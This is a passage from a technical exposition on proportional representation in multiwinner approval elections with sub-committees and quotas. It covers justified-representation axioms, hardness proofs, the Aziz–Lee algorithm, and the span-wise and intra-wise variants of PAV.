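| five sub-committees of two | 50% | 10% |
| ten sub-committees of one | 100% | 10% |

With one seat per sub-committee, IW-JR protects only unanimous groups. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) gives an example in which a fixed 51% of the voters always vote the same way. If the other 49% agree on ten issues, they can lose all ten without any violation of IW-JR, whereas SW-JR would guarantee them a win on at least one.

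Quotas have the same effect on a single board. Without them, 20% of the voters can claim one of five seats. If three seats are reserved for women and two for men, a group needs a third of the voters to claim one of the women's seats under IW-JR, and half to claim one of the men's. A quota meant to make the board more diverse would therefore raise the threshold for every minority that does not vote along gender lines. SW-JR therefore seems the more natural criterion when the sub-committees are parts of one body.

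IW-JR makes more sense if the sub-committees have separate powers. People who want a say on the budget gain little from a seat on the planning committee. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) points out that a group can be large and united enough to deserve representation overall but still have none in a round where all its members agree.

The two criteria cannot always be met together. Suppose four voters fill two sub-committees with two seats each. In the first, voters 1 and 2 approve x, voter 3 approves y and voter 4 approves z. In the second, voters 1 and 2 approve p, and voters 3 and 4 approve nobody. IW-JR requires x to win, because two of the four voters are enough to claim one of the two seats. SW-JR has a threshold of 4/4 = 1, so every voter must approve at least one winner across the two sub-committees, which requires both y and z to win. The first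 sub-committee has only two seats, so x, y and z cannot all win. Electing {y, z} with p meets only SW-JR, and electing {x, y} with p meets only IW-JR.

### When SW-JR is impossible

A single committee can always be chosen to satisfy JR, but Aziz and Lee show that SW-JR cannot always be satisfied. In their example, two voters fill two sub-committees with one seat each. Voter 1 approves only a_1 and voter 2 approves only a_2, and both candidates are competing for the first sub-committee's seat. Since n/k = 2/2 = 1, each voter is entitled to representation by herself. But only one of a_1 and a_2 can win, and neither voter approves any candidate for the second sub-committee, so one voter is left without an approved candidate.

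The same problem can arise with more voters. If 100 voters elect the board of three women and two men, and five groups of 20 each approve a different man and no women, then under SW-JR all five groups are entitled to a winner, but the board has only two seats for men. The threshold is based on all five seats, including the three for women, which can't go to anyone these voters approve.

SW-JR can be impossible to satisfy even when nobody abstains. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) studies votes held over several rounds with one winner in each, which correspond to sub-committees with one seat. It gives an example with six voters and three seats, where SW-JR requires that if two voters share a candidate, at least one of them has an approved winner. For the first seat, each of the 15 possible pairs of voters has its own candidate, approved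 only by those two. For each of the other two seats, each voter approves a candidate whom nobody else approves. The first winner satisfies two voters and the others satisfy at most one each, so at least two voters have no approved winner. Those two share a candidate for the first seat, so every outcome violates SW-JR.

The same problem arises for larger claims. *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (Mavrov, Munagala and Shen, 2023) describes elections in which the quotas leave too few seats for the candidates voters want, so whichever committee is elected, some group would do much better with one that ignores the quotas.

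Yes/no questions are an exception if every voter takes a side on each one. Suppose we decide the first question by majority, and each later one by a majority of the voters who have lost every question so far. Each decision at least halves this group, so after t questions at most n/2^t voters remain, which is fewer than the n/t needed for a claim. With three options per question, choosing the one with the most support among these voters leaves at most (2/3)^t of the electorate, which is also less than 1/t. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, find the same cutoff for a more demanding criterion based on rankings. They can guarantee it if voters have at most three different first choices in each round, but not if they have four.

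### Why it is hard to tell whether an SW-JR outcome exists

Some elections have no outcome that meets SW-JR, and Aziz and Lee prove that deciding whether a given election has one is NP-complete. Their proof converts Set Cover, a problem known to be hard, into an SCV election. Set Cover starts with a set of elements {1, ..., n}, a list of subsets S_1, ..., S_t that together contain all the elements, and a number k′. The question is whether some k′ of the subsets together contain every element.

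The election has one voter for each element and two candidate subsets:

- C_1 = {a_1, ..., a_n} has n seats, and nobody approves any of its candidates.
- C_2 = {s_1, ..., s_t} has k′ seats, and voter i approves s_j exactly when element i belongs to S_j.

The n candidates in C_1 all win automatically. They serve only to raise the total number of seats to k = n + k′, so that n/k is below 1. Since each voter approves at least one candidate, each is then entitled to representation on her own. An outcome therefore meets SW-JR exactly when every voter approves one of the k′ winners in C_2, which means that the k′ corresponding subsets together contain all the elements. So an SW-JR outcome exists exactly when the answer to the Set Cover problem is yes.

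For example, take five elements and the subsets S_1 = {1, 2, 3}, S_2 = {2, 4}, S_3 = {3, 4} and S_4 = {4, 5}, with k′ = 2. The ballots of voters 1 to 5 are {s_1}, {s_1, s_2}, {s_1, s_3}, {s_2, s_3, s_4} and {s_4}. Electing s_1 and s_4 gives every voter an approved winner, because S_1 and S_4 together contain all five elements. If k′ were 1, no outcome would meet SW-JR, because no single subset contains all five.

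A fast method for finding SW-JR outcomes whenever they exist would thus also solve Set Cover quickly, and no such method exists unless P = NP. The problem is in NP because we can quickly check whether a proposed outcome meets SW-JR. The proof shows only that the worst cases are hard, and real elections don't usually have as many uncontested seats as voters. In a town with two sub-committees and a dozen candidates, a computer can go through all the outcomes.

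### Weak-SW-JR

SW-JR fails when groups agree only on candidates for seats that other groups also need. **Weak-SW-JR** removes this obstacle by giving a claim only to groups that agree in every candidate subset. For every group of voters X:

if |X| ≥ n/k and (⋂_{i ∈ X} A_i) ∩ C_j ≠ ∅ for every j, then W ∩ ⋃_{i ∈ X} A_i ≠ ∅

Any outcome that meets SW-JR also meets weak-SW-JR, because a group that shares a candidate in every subset also shares one in some subset. The converse does not hold, as the small election shows. Voters 3 and 4 are the only group that qualifies under weak-SW-JR, since they share b and c3, so it is enough for b or c3 to win. This allows 18 of the 30 outcomes, including {c, d, c3}, which meets neither SW-JR nor IW-JR.

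An outcome that meets weak-SW-JR always exists, and we can build one starting with all seats empty. As long as some group of at least n/k voters shares an approved candidate in every subset and has no approved winner, we elect the group's shared candidate to any sub-committee with an empty seat. The group has a candidate for every sub-committee, so it doesn't matter which ones are already full. Each step gives at least n/k more voters an approved winner, so after k steps all n voters have one. If the process stops earlier, no group with a claim remains, and we can fill the other seats in any way. This isn't a practical method, because such groups can be hard to find, but Aziz and Lee give a polynomial-time rule that always meets both weak-SW-JR and IW-JR.

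Aziz and Lee show that neither criterion implies the other, using an example in which 12 voters fill one seat from C_1 = {c_1, ..., c_8} and two from C_2 = {a, b, c}.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| i = 1, ..., 6 | {c_i, a} |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | {c_7, b} |
| 11, 12 | {c_8, c} |

The threshold for weak-SW-JR is 12/3 = 4. Voters 1 to 6 all approve a, but each of them approves a different candidate in C_1, so only voters 7 to 10 have a claim. For IW-JR, the thresholds are 12 in C_1 and 6 in C_2, so only voters 1 to 6 have a claim, and only electing a satisfies it.

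| Outcome | Weak-SW-JR | IW-JR | SW-JR |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c_1, b, c} | yes | no | no |
| {c_1, a, c} | no | yes | no |
| {c_7, a, c} | yes | yes | yes |

### What weak-SW-JR gives up

Requiring a group to agree everywhere is strict, because a single disagreement or abstention can cancel its claim. Elkind and colleagues mention an example with ten rounds. All voters agree on a candidate in the first nine, but each approves a different candidate in the last, so Weak-SW-JR imposes no requirement.

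IW-JR would still protect these voters because they are unanimous in nine rounds, but a single dissenter removes that protection. Suppose 99 of 100 voters agree on nine of ten issues and scatter their votes on the tenth. An outcome that goes against them on all nine satisfies both IW-JR and weak-SW-JR, although 98 or 99 of them get nothing they approve. SW-JR rules this outcome out, since ten voters who share a candidate are enough for a claim to representation.

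This lets whoever draws up the ballot make weak-SW-JR ineffective. If the organisers add one sub-committee with so many obscure candidates that none of them gets n/k approvals, no group has a claim to representation. A group can protect itself by agreeing on a candidate to approve for each sub-committee, including those it doesn't care about, but that rewards groups more for being organised than for sharing opinions.

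In a referendum, if all the members of a group leave the same proposition blank, weak-SW-JR guarantees them nothing on the questions they did answer. If a blank counts as approving neither "yes" nor "no", the members do not share an approved answer to every question, so the group has no claim under weak-SW-JR. If a blank counts as approving both, every member automatically approves the winning answer to that proposition, so the group's claim is already met.

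We cannot guarantee an approved winner to every group of n/k voters that agrees in only 90% of the sub-committees, as a construction by Chandak and colleagues shows. Suppose 40 voters fill 20 sub-committees with one seat each, so n/k = 2. In 18 of them, every pair of voters has a candidate whom only those two approve. In the other two, each voter approves only a candidate of her own. The winners satisfy at most 18 × 2 + 2 = 38 voters, so at least two voters have no approved winner, even though they share an approved candidate in 18 of the 20 sub-committees.

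The criterion can instead require a larger group when there is less agreement. For sub-committees with one seat each, Chandak and colleagues give a claim to any group that agrees in k′ of them and contains at least n/k′ voters. With ten sub-committees, a group that agrees in only five needs 20% of the voters, compared with 10% for a group that agrees in all ten. Some outcome always meets this criterion. It would protect the 99 voters above, since they agree in nine sub-committees and 100/9 is only about 11.

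#### Large groups

Even when a group has a claim, each of the three criteria directly guarantees only that one member will approve one winner. The criteria imply a little more, because any part of the group with enough voters has its own claim. If 49 of 100 voters agree on ten issues, weak-SW-JR ensures that at most nine of them approve none of the winners.

IW-JR, SW-JR and weak-SW-JR guarantee a voter at most one approved winner. Suppose 90 voters agree with each other on all ten issues, and the other ten voters always want the opposite. An outcome that sides with the ten voters on nine issues and with the 90 on one meets all three criteria. No sensible rule would choose it, so these criteria are best read as minimum requirements. Guaranteeing more winners to larger groups requires stronger definitions.

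### Checking an outcome

A town may want to check whether a result is fair without knowing how anyone arrived at it. For SW-JR and IW-JR this is easy. Aziz and Lee adapt a test that Aziz and colleagues devised for a single committee:

- For SW-JR, count for each candidate c the supporters who have no approved winner at all. The outcome fails if any count reaches n/k.
- For IW-JR, count for each candidate c in C_j the supporters who have no approved winner in W_j. The outcome fails if any count reaches n/k_j.

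The tests work because the members of any group with an unmet claim all approve some common candidate, so that candidate's count includes all of them and reaches the threshold. Conversely, if a count reaches the threshold, the voters in it form a group with an unmet claim. In the small election, the outcome {b, c, c5} leaves out voters 1 and 2, who both approve a, so the count for a is 2 and the outcome fails SW-JR. The number of steps in the tests grows roughly with the number of voters times the number of candidates.

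This shortcut doesn't work for weak-SW-JR, because the members of a group must share a candidate in every subset, and a count for one candidate covers only one subset. We could instead take every combination of one candidate from each subset and count the voters who approve all the candidates in it but no winner. The outcome fails weak-SW-JR if any of these counts reaches n/k. The board with six women and five men standing requires 6 × 5 = 30 counts. Ten subsets of five candidates each require almost ten million, and every extra subset of that size multiplies the number by five.

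Aziz and Lee conjectured that checking whether an outcome satisfies weak-SW-JR is coNP-complete. Elkind and colleagues have since proved this for sub-committees with one seat, even if each has only three candidates. The general problem is also coNP-complete, because it includes this case and because a group with an unmet claim is a short proof that an outcome fails.

Their proof starts from the Clique problem, which asks whether q people in a given population all know each other. For a population of v people, they build an election with v one-seat sub-committees, one for each person, and candidates p_1, p_2 and p_3 in each. Every person votes as follows:

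- In her own sub-committee, she approves only p_2.
- In the sub-committee of someone she knows, she approves p_1 and p_2.
- In the sub-committee of a stranger, she approves only p_1.

A further (q − 1)v voters approve p_3 in every sub-committee, and p_3 wins every seat. With qv voters and v seats, a group needs at least q members to have a claim. Two people who don't know each other cannot belong to the same group with a claim, because each approves only p_2 in her own sub-committee, where the other approves only p_1. People who all know each other agree on p_2 in their own sub-committees and on p_1 in all the others. The outcome therefore fails weak-SW-JR exactly when some q people all know each other.

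Referenda are much easier to check. Voters who take a side on every question and lose every time all agree with each other, so we only have to count them and compare the number with n/k. Checking is also fast when there are few sub-committees, because there are few combinations of candidates to try.

In other cases with one seat per sub-committee, a stricter criterion can be easier to check. Teh (2026), in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, proposes one that implies weak-SW-JR and can be verified in polynomial time. One step of the test finds, for each sub-committee, the largest number of voters without any approved winner who approve the same candidate. If these numbers add up to more than n, the outcome fails the stricter criterion. If they add up to less than n, the outcome meets weak-SW-JR, because a group denied the representation that weak-SW-JR requires would add at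 least n/k to the total in each of the k sub-committees. When the total is n or more, weak-SW-JR may still hold, since the largest groups in different sub-committees can consist of different people.

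## Which rules meet the sub-committee axioms, and where do they fail?

IW-JR applies justified representation (JR) to each sub-committee separately. We can meet it by running any rule that guarantees JR for a single committee once for each candidate subset. But separate runs can leave the same large, united group unrepresented every time, which weak-SW-JR forbids. Aziz and Lee found a fast algorithm that always meets both criteria. They also considered two natural extensions of PAV, each of which meets only one.

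### The Aziz–Lee algorithm

The algorithm builds on a rule that Aziz and colleagues call Greedy Approval Voting, which is the greedy version of Chamberlin–Courant from the single-committee setting. That rule keeps electing the candidate with the most supporters among voters who have no approved winner yet. With several sub-committees, "no approved winner yet" can mean none in this sub-committee or none anywhere, and the algorithm uses both meanings:

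1. In the separate stage, take each candidate subset C_j in turn. Count every candidate's supporters among the voters who have no approved winner in C_j. If the highest count is at least n/k_j, elect that candidate and count again. Stop when no count is high enough or the sub-committee is full.
2. In the joint stage, look at all the sub-committees that still have an empty seat. Count every unelected candidate's supporters among the voters who have no approved winner anywhere. If the highest count is at least n/k, elect that candidate and count again.
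3. Fill any seats that are still empty in any way.

In the small election with six voters, C_1 has two seats and C_2 has one.

| Stage | Threshold | Highest count | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, C_1 | 3 | b, with voters 3, 4 and 5 | b |
| Separate, C_1 again | 3 | a, with voters 1 and 2 | nobody |
| Separate, C_2 | 6 | c3, with voters 3 and 4 | nobody |
| Joint | 2 | a, with voters 1 and 2 | a |
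| Open seat in C_2 | none | | anyone |

Candidate a misses the threshold for C_1 but meets the lower joint threshold. Once a is elected, only voter 6 has no approved winner, and one voter is too few to claim a seat. The algorithm allows the last seat to go to either c3, which gives the highest total of approvals, or c5, which gives every voter an approved winner.

Each count goes through the ballots once, and there are at most k elections, so the algorithm is fast even for a large town.

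### Why it always meets both criteria

The outcome meets IW-JR for the same reason that the greedy rule meets JR for a single committee. If no member of a group with a claim in C_j approved any winner there, the separate stage could only have stopped because the sub-committee was full. But each of its k_j winners would have represented at least n/k_j new voters, so together they would have represented all n voters, including that group, which is a contradiction.

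Now suppose the outcome fails weak-SW-JR. Then some group of at least n/k voters shares a candidate in every subset, but none of its members approves any winner. While any seat was empty, the group's shared candidate for it had a count of at least n/k, so the joint stage must have continued until every seat was full. To get a contradiction, we need to show that every voter had an approved winner by then.

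The difficulty is that the separate stage may have elected several candidates with the same supporters, one in each sub-committee. We therefore can't add up the voters it represented in different sub-committees. Aziz and Lee get around this with a counting lemma. Let k′_j be the number of seats that the separate stage filled in C_j. Then

(k′_1 + ... + k′_ℓ) / k ≤ max_j (k′_j / k_j)

The left-hand side is the share of all seats that the stage filled. This is the average of the shares filled in each sub-committee, weighted by sub-committee size, so it can't exceed the largest of those shares.

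Suppose the separate stage filled 40% of all the seats. By the lemma, it filled at least 40% of the seats in some sub-committee. Each winner there represents at least n/k_j new voters, so together they represent at least 40% of the electorate. In the joint stage, each winner represents at least n/k voters who had no approved winner before, so the winners of the other 60% of the seats represent at least another 60% of the electorate. Every voter then has an approved winner. The same argument works for any percentage.

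The proof uses the group's agreement in every subset only to ensure that the group has a candidate for whichever seat is empty. If a group agrees in only one subset, that sub-committee may already be full, so the algorithm doesn't guarantee SW-JR, which no rule can guarantee.

Running the algorithm is much easier than checking whether an arbitrary outcome meets weak-SW-JR, a problem that Elkind and colleagues proved is coNP-complete. But if a town publishes its ballots, anyone can repeat the count and check whether the winners include everyone elected in the two stages. If they do, the outcome meets both criteria.

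### What the algorithm leaves open

The joint stage ignores a voter once she approves of one winner, and the separate stage ignores her in a sub-committee once she approves of one winner there. Neither stage gives a group more seats for being larger or for agreeing on more candidates.

In the earlier example of a board of three women and two men, 60 voters approve w1, w2, w3, m1 and m2, and the other 40 approve the remaining candidates. The separate stage elects w1, w4 and m1, so every voter has an approved winner. The algorithm can then fill the two open seats with w5 and m3, which gives the 40 voters three of the five board members, or with w2 and m2, which gives the 60 voters four.

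This is easy to improve. Both criteria already hold when the joint stage ends, and adding winners can't break them, so we can fill the open seats by any rule. Filling them by approvals gives the 60 voters four seats, while filling them to maximize the PAV score gives the 60 voters three seats and the 40 voters two, which matches their shares. Aziz and Lee leave the choice open because they aim to show that a suitable outcome exists and is easy to find.

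### Two ways to extend PAV

Under PAV, a voter who approves x winners contributes r(x) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x points, with r(0) = 0, so each additional winner adds less. With several sub-committees, we have to decide whether a winner in another sub-committee counts as the voter's next winner or as a new first winner.

**Span-wise PAV (SW-PAV)** counts a voter's winners across all the sub-committees:

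SW-PAV(W) = Σ_i r(|A_i ∩ W|)

**Intra-wise PAV (IW-PAV)** starts counting afresh in each one:

IW-PAV(W) = Σ_i Σ_j r(|A_i ∩ W_j|)

SW-PAV and IW-PAV both elect the outcome with the highest score among those that meet the quotas. A voter who approves two winners in one sub-committee and one in another adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1 5/6 points to the SW-PAV score and (1 + 1/2) + 1 = 2 1/2 points to the IW-PAV score.

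In the small election, electing c3 would give voters 3 and 4 a second approved winner, in C_2, alongside b in C_1. Under SW-PAV, this adds half a point for each voter, or one point in total. Electing c5 instead would also add one point, for voter 6, so {a, b, c3} and {a, b, c5} tie at 6 points. Under IW-PAV, c3 adds a full point for each of voters 3 and 4, so {a, b, c3} beats {a, b, c5} by 7 to 6.

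When every sub-committee has one seat, a voter can have at most one approved winner in each, so IW-PAV elects the most-approved candidate for each seat. In a referendum, it is the same as issue-wise majority, so it has the same paradoxes.

#### Dividing the same seats differently

How well IW-PAV represents minorities depends heavily on how the seats are divided among the sub-committees. Suppose 100 voters fill ten seats. In every candidate subset, 60 voters approve one full slate of candidates and 40 approve another. The table gives the larger group's seats first, then the smaller group's.

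| Division of the ten seats | Aziz–Lee algorithm | IW-PAV | SW-PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| one committee of ten | 1–1, with 8 open | 6–4 | 6–4 |
| two sub-committees of five | 2–2, with 6 open | 6–4 | 6–4 |
| five sub-committees of two | 5–1, with 4 open | 5–5 | 6–4 |
| ten sub-committees of one | 1–1, with 8 open | 10–0 | 6–4 |

With two seats in a sub-committee, IW-PAV gives 100 points if each group gets one seat and 90 if the larger group gets both. The smaller group therefore wins a seat in all five sub-committees, which is more than its share. With one seat in each, the larger group wins every seat. These rounding errors all go the same way, and IW-PAV cannot correct them because it never compares sub-committees. SW-PAV compares them, and dividing the seats into sub-committees makes no difference to its result here.

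#### Are voters better off with winners in different places?

IW-PAV suits voters who want their winners spread across the sub-committees. If voters care only about how many of their approved candidates win, the rule is not Pareto efficient. Suppose five voters fill two seats from C_1 = {p, q, r} and two from C_2 = {s, t, u}. Voters 1 and 2 approve {p, q, s}, voters 3 and 4 approve {r, t, u}, and voter 5 approves {p, q}. IW-PAV elects r with either p or q, and s with either t or u, so voters 1 to 4 get two approved winners each and voter 5 gets one. Electing {p, q} and {t, u} would give all five voters two.

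| Outcome | Approved winners of voters 1, 2 | Approved winners of voters 3, 4 | Approved winners of voter 5 | IW-PAV | SW-PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, r, s, t} | 2 each | 2 each | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| {p, q, t, u} | 2 each | 2 each | 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

IW-PAV elects {p, r, s, t}, or an equivalent outcome with q in place of p or u in place of t. Under {p, q, t, u}, voter 5 would have one more approved winner and nobody would have fewer, but voters 1 to 4 would each lose all representation in one sub-committee. Those four voters could reasonably object if one sub-committee handles finance and the other planning, but they seem to have no reason to if the seats are the women's and men's places on one board.

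SW-PAV is always Pareto efficient with respect to the number of approved winners each voter has, because giving some voter more approved winners and no voter fewer would raise the score.

### What each version of PAV guarantees

IW-PAV meets IW-JR. Its score is a sum with one part for each sub-committee, and the choice in one subset doesn't limit the choice in another, so the rule elects a highest-scoring PAV committee in every subset. PAV committees meet JR. They also meet EJR+, so if a group is large enough to claim two seats in a sub-committee and agrees on enough candidates, at least one member approves two of the winners there. The Aziz–Lee algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

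SW-PAV meets weak-SW-JR. The proof depends on finding a winner whose removal lowers the score only slightly. As with a single committee, the voters' losses in score from removing each winner in turn add up to the number of voters who have an approved winner. Aziz and Huang (2017), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation*, conclude that at least one of the k removals lowers the score by no more than 1/k of that number.

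Suppose that an SW-PAV outcome fails weak-SW-JR. Then at least n/k voters share a candidate in every subset and approve no winner. At most n − n/k voters have an approved winner, so for some winner w,

cost of removing w ≤ (n − n/k) / k = n/k − n/k²

Under the quotas, only another candidate from the same subset can take w's seat. Every subset contains a candidate whom the whole group approves. Electing the one from w's subset gives each member of the group their first approved winner, which adds at least n/k points. The swap therefore raises the score by at least n/k², so the original outcome did not have the highest score.

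If the group agreed in only some subsets, the winner whose removal lowers the score least might be in a subset where the group has no agreed candidate as a replacement. The Aziz–Lee proof depends on agreement in every subset for the same reason.

SW-PAV also gives larger groups more representation, which weak-SW-JR does not require. Masařík and colleagues proved that PAV satisfies a version of EJR under a wide class of constraints, including exact quotas on disjoint subsets.

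### Where each version fails

#### IW-PAV leaves out a united group

Aziz and Lee show that IW-PAV can fail weak-SW-JR with only 12 voters. There are two sub-committees with two seats each, one filled from {a, b, c} and the other from {a′, b′, c′}. Voters 1 to 5 approve {a, a′}, voters 6 to 9 approve {b, b′}, and voters 10 to 12 approve {c, c′}.

| Outcome | Approved winners of voters 1–5 | Approved winners of voters 6–9 | Approved winners of voters 10–12 | IW-PAV | SW-PAV |
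|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, a′, b′} | 2 each | 2 each | 0 | 18 | 13.5 |
| {a, b, a′, c′} | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 17 | 14.5 |

The candidates with the most supporters are a and b in one sub-committee and a′ and b′ in the other, so IW-PAV elects {a, b, a′, b′}. Voters 10 to 12 then have no winner they approve, although they agree in both subsets and meet the threshold of 12/4 = 3 voters. SW-PAV elects {a, b, a′, c′}, or {a, c, a′, b′} with the same score. Electing c′ adds 3 points, while electing b′ instead would add only 2, because voters 6 to 9 already have one winner and a second is worth half a point to each of them.

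IW-PAV doesn't violate IW-JR here, because a group needs six voters to claim a seat in either sub-committee and this one has only three. IW-PAV fills each sub-committee without regard to the group's loss in the other.

#### SW-PAV passes over a large group

SW-PAV can fail IW-JR because it gives less weight to voters who already have approved winners in other sub-committees. The first published example of this does not work with its stated quotas, because the highest-scoring outcome (17 5/6) represents the group in question. In a simpler example that does work, twelve voters fill one seat from {a, b}, one from {a′, b′} and two from {a″, b″, c″}. Voters 1 to 6 approve {a, a′, a″}, voters 7 to 9 approve only b″, and voters 10 to 12 approve only c″.

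| Outcome | Approved winners of voters 1–6 | Approved winners of voters 7–9 | Approved winners of voters 10–12 | SW-PAV | IW-PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, a′, b″, c″} | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 15 | 18 |
| {a, a′, a″, b″} | 3 each | 1 each | 0 | 14 | 21 |

The IW-JR threshold for the third sub-committee is 12/2 = 6 voters. Voters 1 to 6 all approve a″, so they have a claim to one of that sub-committee's two seats. But they already have a and a′, so a″ would be their third winner and would add only 6 × 1/3 = 2 points. Electing c″ adds 3, so SW-PAV elects {a, a′, b″, c″}.

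If the seats are all on one body, SW-PAV's choice looks better, because every voter approves at least one winner and the largest group approves the most. Meeting IW-JR would leave either voters 7 to 9 or voters 10 to 12 with no winner they approve. But if the third sub-committee sets the budget, SW-PAV's choice gives half the electorate no say in it, and their two seats elsewhere may not make up for that.

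The same election shows why the Aziz–Lee algorithm puts the separate stage before the joint one. The separate stage elects a″ immediately. The joint stage, which has a threshold of 3, then gives the last seat in that sub-committee to b″ or c″. If the joint stage ran first, it could elect a first, and voters 1 to 6 would no longer count. It would then elect b″ and c″, leaving no seat for a″.

### Missing an SW-JR outcome that exists

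Some elections have no SW-JR outcome, but a rule could still satisfy SW-JR whenever such an outcome exists. Neither version of PAV does so, as another election with 12 voters shows. One seat is filled from C_1 = {a, b, c} and two from C_2 = {p_1, ..., p_10, q}.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| i = 1, ..., 5 | {a, p_i} |
| i = 6, ..., 10 | {b, p_i} |
| 11, 12 | {c, q} |

The threshold is 12/3 = 4. Voters 1 to 5 all approve a, and voters 6 to 10 all approve b, so any four voters from the same group have a claim. SW-JR therefore allows at most three voters in each group to be without an approved winner. Only one of a and b can win, so the other group needs both seats in C_2. The only outcomes that meet SW-JR are those like {a, p_6, p_7} and their mirror images with b.

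This outcome scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points under both versions of PAV. Replacing p_7 with q loses one voter's point and gains two others, so {a, p_6, q} scores 8, the highest possible score under both. This new outcome fails SW-JR because voters 7 to 10 all approve b but approve none of the winners.

Aziz and Lee see this as a trade-off between the voters' total satisfaction and SW-JR. The example isn't especially favorable to SW-JR, since {a, p_6, p_7} leaves five voters without an approved winner and {a, p_6, q} leaves only four. The first outcome still does better under SW-JR because its five unrepresented voters are split into groups of three and two, each too small to violate the axiom.

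The Aziz–Lee algorithm elects a or b in the joint stage and leaves both seats in C_2 open. Filling them by approvals elects q, so the outcome also fails SW-JR. In the election with a″, b″ and c″, the algorithm never returns the SW-JR outcome {a, a′, b″, c″}, because its separate stage elects a″. Trying every outcome would find one that meets SW-JR if one exists, but no polynomial-time method can always do this unless P = NP.

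### Computing the two versions

Both versions of PAV are NP-hard to compute, because both are the same as ordinary PAV when there is only one subset. When each subset has one seat, IW-PAV becomes easy, as it only has to find the most-approved candidate for each seat. Chandak and colleagues note that SW-PAV remains NP-hard even then.

The sequential version of PAV is a quick substitute that fills the seats one at a time, always choosing the candidate who adds the most points. Aziz and colleagues showed that it can fail JR even for a single committee, so it can fail both IW-JR and weak-SW-JR.

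**Local search**, which also works for PAV with a single committee, does better. The only change is that each swap must stay within one subset. The proof that SW-PAV meets weak-SW-JR shows that whenever an outcome fails the criterion, some swap raises its score by at least n/k². So once the search finds no more swaps that gain this much, the outcome meets weak-SW-JR, even if its score is not the highest.

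With four seats, the search makes at most 33 swaps. In the election where IW-PAV chose {a, b, a′, b′}, each swap must gain at least 12/16 = 0.75 points. Replacing b′ with c′ gains one point, and the search then stops at {a, b, a′, c′}, which represents everyone.

Aziz and Huang use swaps to find EJR committees in polynomial time, and they point out that the search can start from a default committee. An organisation can therefore make its existing sub-committees fairer by replacing a few members. The result can still fail IW-JR, though. If the search starts at {a, a′, b″, c″} in the example where SW-PAV fails that criterion, it stays there, because this outcome already has the highest score.

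For a single committee, Dong's hardness result implies that no polynomial-time method that guarantees JR can always be Pareto efficient unless P = NP. This applies to local search and to the Aziz–Lee algorithm, no matter how the latter fills the open seats, as long as it does so in polynomial time.

The table compares the rules. Pareto efficiency here assumes that voters care only about how many of their approved candidates win.

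| Rule | IW-JR | Weak-SW-JR | SW-JR whenever possible | Pareto efficient | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval voting | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Aziz–Lee algorithm | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| IW-PAV | yes | no | no | no | not unless P = NP |
| SW-PAV | no | yes | no | yes | not unless P = NP |
| Local search for SW-PAV | no | yes | no | no | yes |

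## Is there one definition of a group's fair claim that works under any quotas?

SW-JR sometimes requires more than the quotas allow, and under weak-SW-JR a group loses its claim over a single disagreement. Both criteria use the same threshold whichever seats a group cares about, whereas Masařík and colleagues let it depend on those seats. They compare what the group wants with what the other voters could ask for in return, which can be done under quotas, budgets or any other limit on who can win together.

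### Feasible sets and matroids

**Feasibility constraints** are a family F of sets of candidates that may win together. Masařík and colleagues also count every subset of a permitted outcome as feasible. For a board of three women and two men, {w1, m1} is feasible because adding two women and one man completes the board, but no set with three men is feasible.

The constraints form a **matroid** if, for any two feasible sets X and Y with X smaller than Y, we can add some member of Y that is not in X to X and keep it feasible. Fixed quotas on separate candidate subsets have this property. If X is smaller than Y, some subset C_j has fewer members in X than in Y. Y has at most k_j members from C_j, so X has fewer than k_j, and we can add to X any member of C_j that is in Y but not in X. Masařík and colleagues prove that quotas that set a minimum and a maximum for each subset also form a matroid.

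Two kinds of election described earlier are not matroids:

- With a budget of £10,000, a city can fund one project that costs £10,000 or two that cost £5,000 each. The single large project is a smaller set than the pair, but the city can't add either small project to it.
- A committee of two must contain a northerner and a southerner, and also a lawyer and an accountant. The set with only a northern lawyer is smaller than the pair of a northern accountant and a southern lawyer. But adding the first would give two northerners, and adding the second would give two lawyers.

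Elections in which people can also vote against candidates are not matroids either, according to *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025).

In a matroid, if removing several winners would make room for a new candidate, then removing just one of them is enough. On the board, for example, a new woman always displaces exactly one woman. The city's constraint is not a matroid, because the large project displaces two small ones.

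### What a group deserves

Suppose a group S wants ℓ seats. That is ℓ/|S| seats per member, and at the same rate the other n − |S| voters could ask for ℓ × (n − |S|)/|S| seats. The group **deserves ℓ candidates** if, for every feasible set T with

|T| ≤ ℓ × (n − |S|) / |S|

there is a set X of at least ℓ candidates, all approved by every member of S, such that T ∪ X is feasible. In other words, whatever the others could fairly ask for, the group can still add ℓ of its shared candidates. The bound has to include equality. Otherwise two halves of the electorate could both deserve the only seat.

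**Base EJR** requires that in every group that deserves ℓ candidates, at least one member approves at least ℓ winners. For a single committee, it implies EJR. For example, suppose there are ten seats and 30% of the voters all approve the same three candidates. At the rate of three seats per 30% of voters, the other 70% can ask for seven. The two claims add up to the ten seats available, so the group deserves three candidates.

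With several sub-committees, the hardest T to deal with is one that takes up the seats the group cares about. Suppose these are K seats, and the group shares enough candidates to fill them all. The group then deserves the largest whole number of seats below

α(K + 1)

where α is its share of the voters. On the board, 60 of the 100 voters approve w1, w2, w3, m1 and m2, and the other 40 approve the remaining candidates. For K = 5, the formula gives 3.6 for the larger group and 2.4 for the smaller, so they deserve three seats and two.

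K counts only seats that the group has candidates for. Skowron's lecture slides describe a committee of 50 men and 50 women, and a group of 30% of the voters who approve 100 of the women. The group deserves 15 seats, which is 30% of the women's seats rather than 30% of all 100. If it claimed 16, the other voters could ask for 37 women, which would leave only 13 seats for the group.

Masařík and colleagues also give an example in which the group shares fewer candidates than there are seats. The quotas are 10 seats for C_1 and 20 for C_2, and each subset has 100 candidates. A group with 41% of the voters shares 11 candidates in C_2 and none in C_1.

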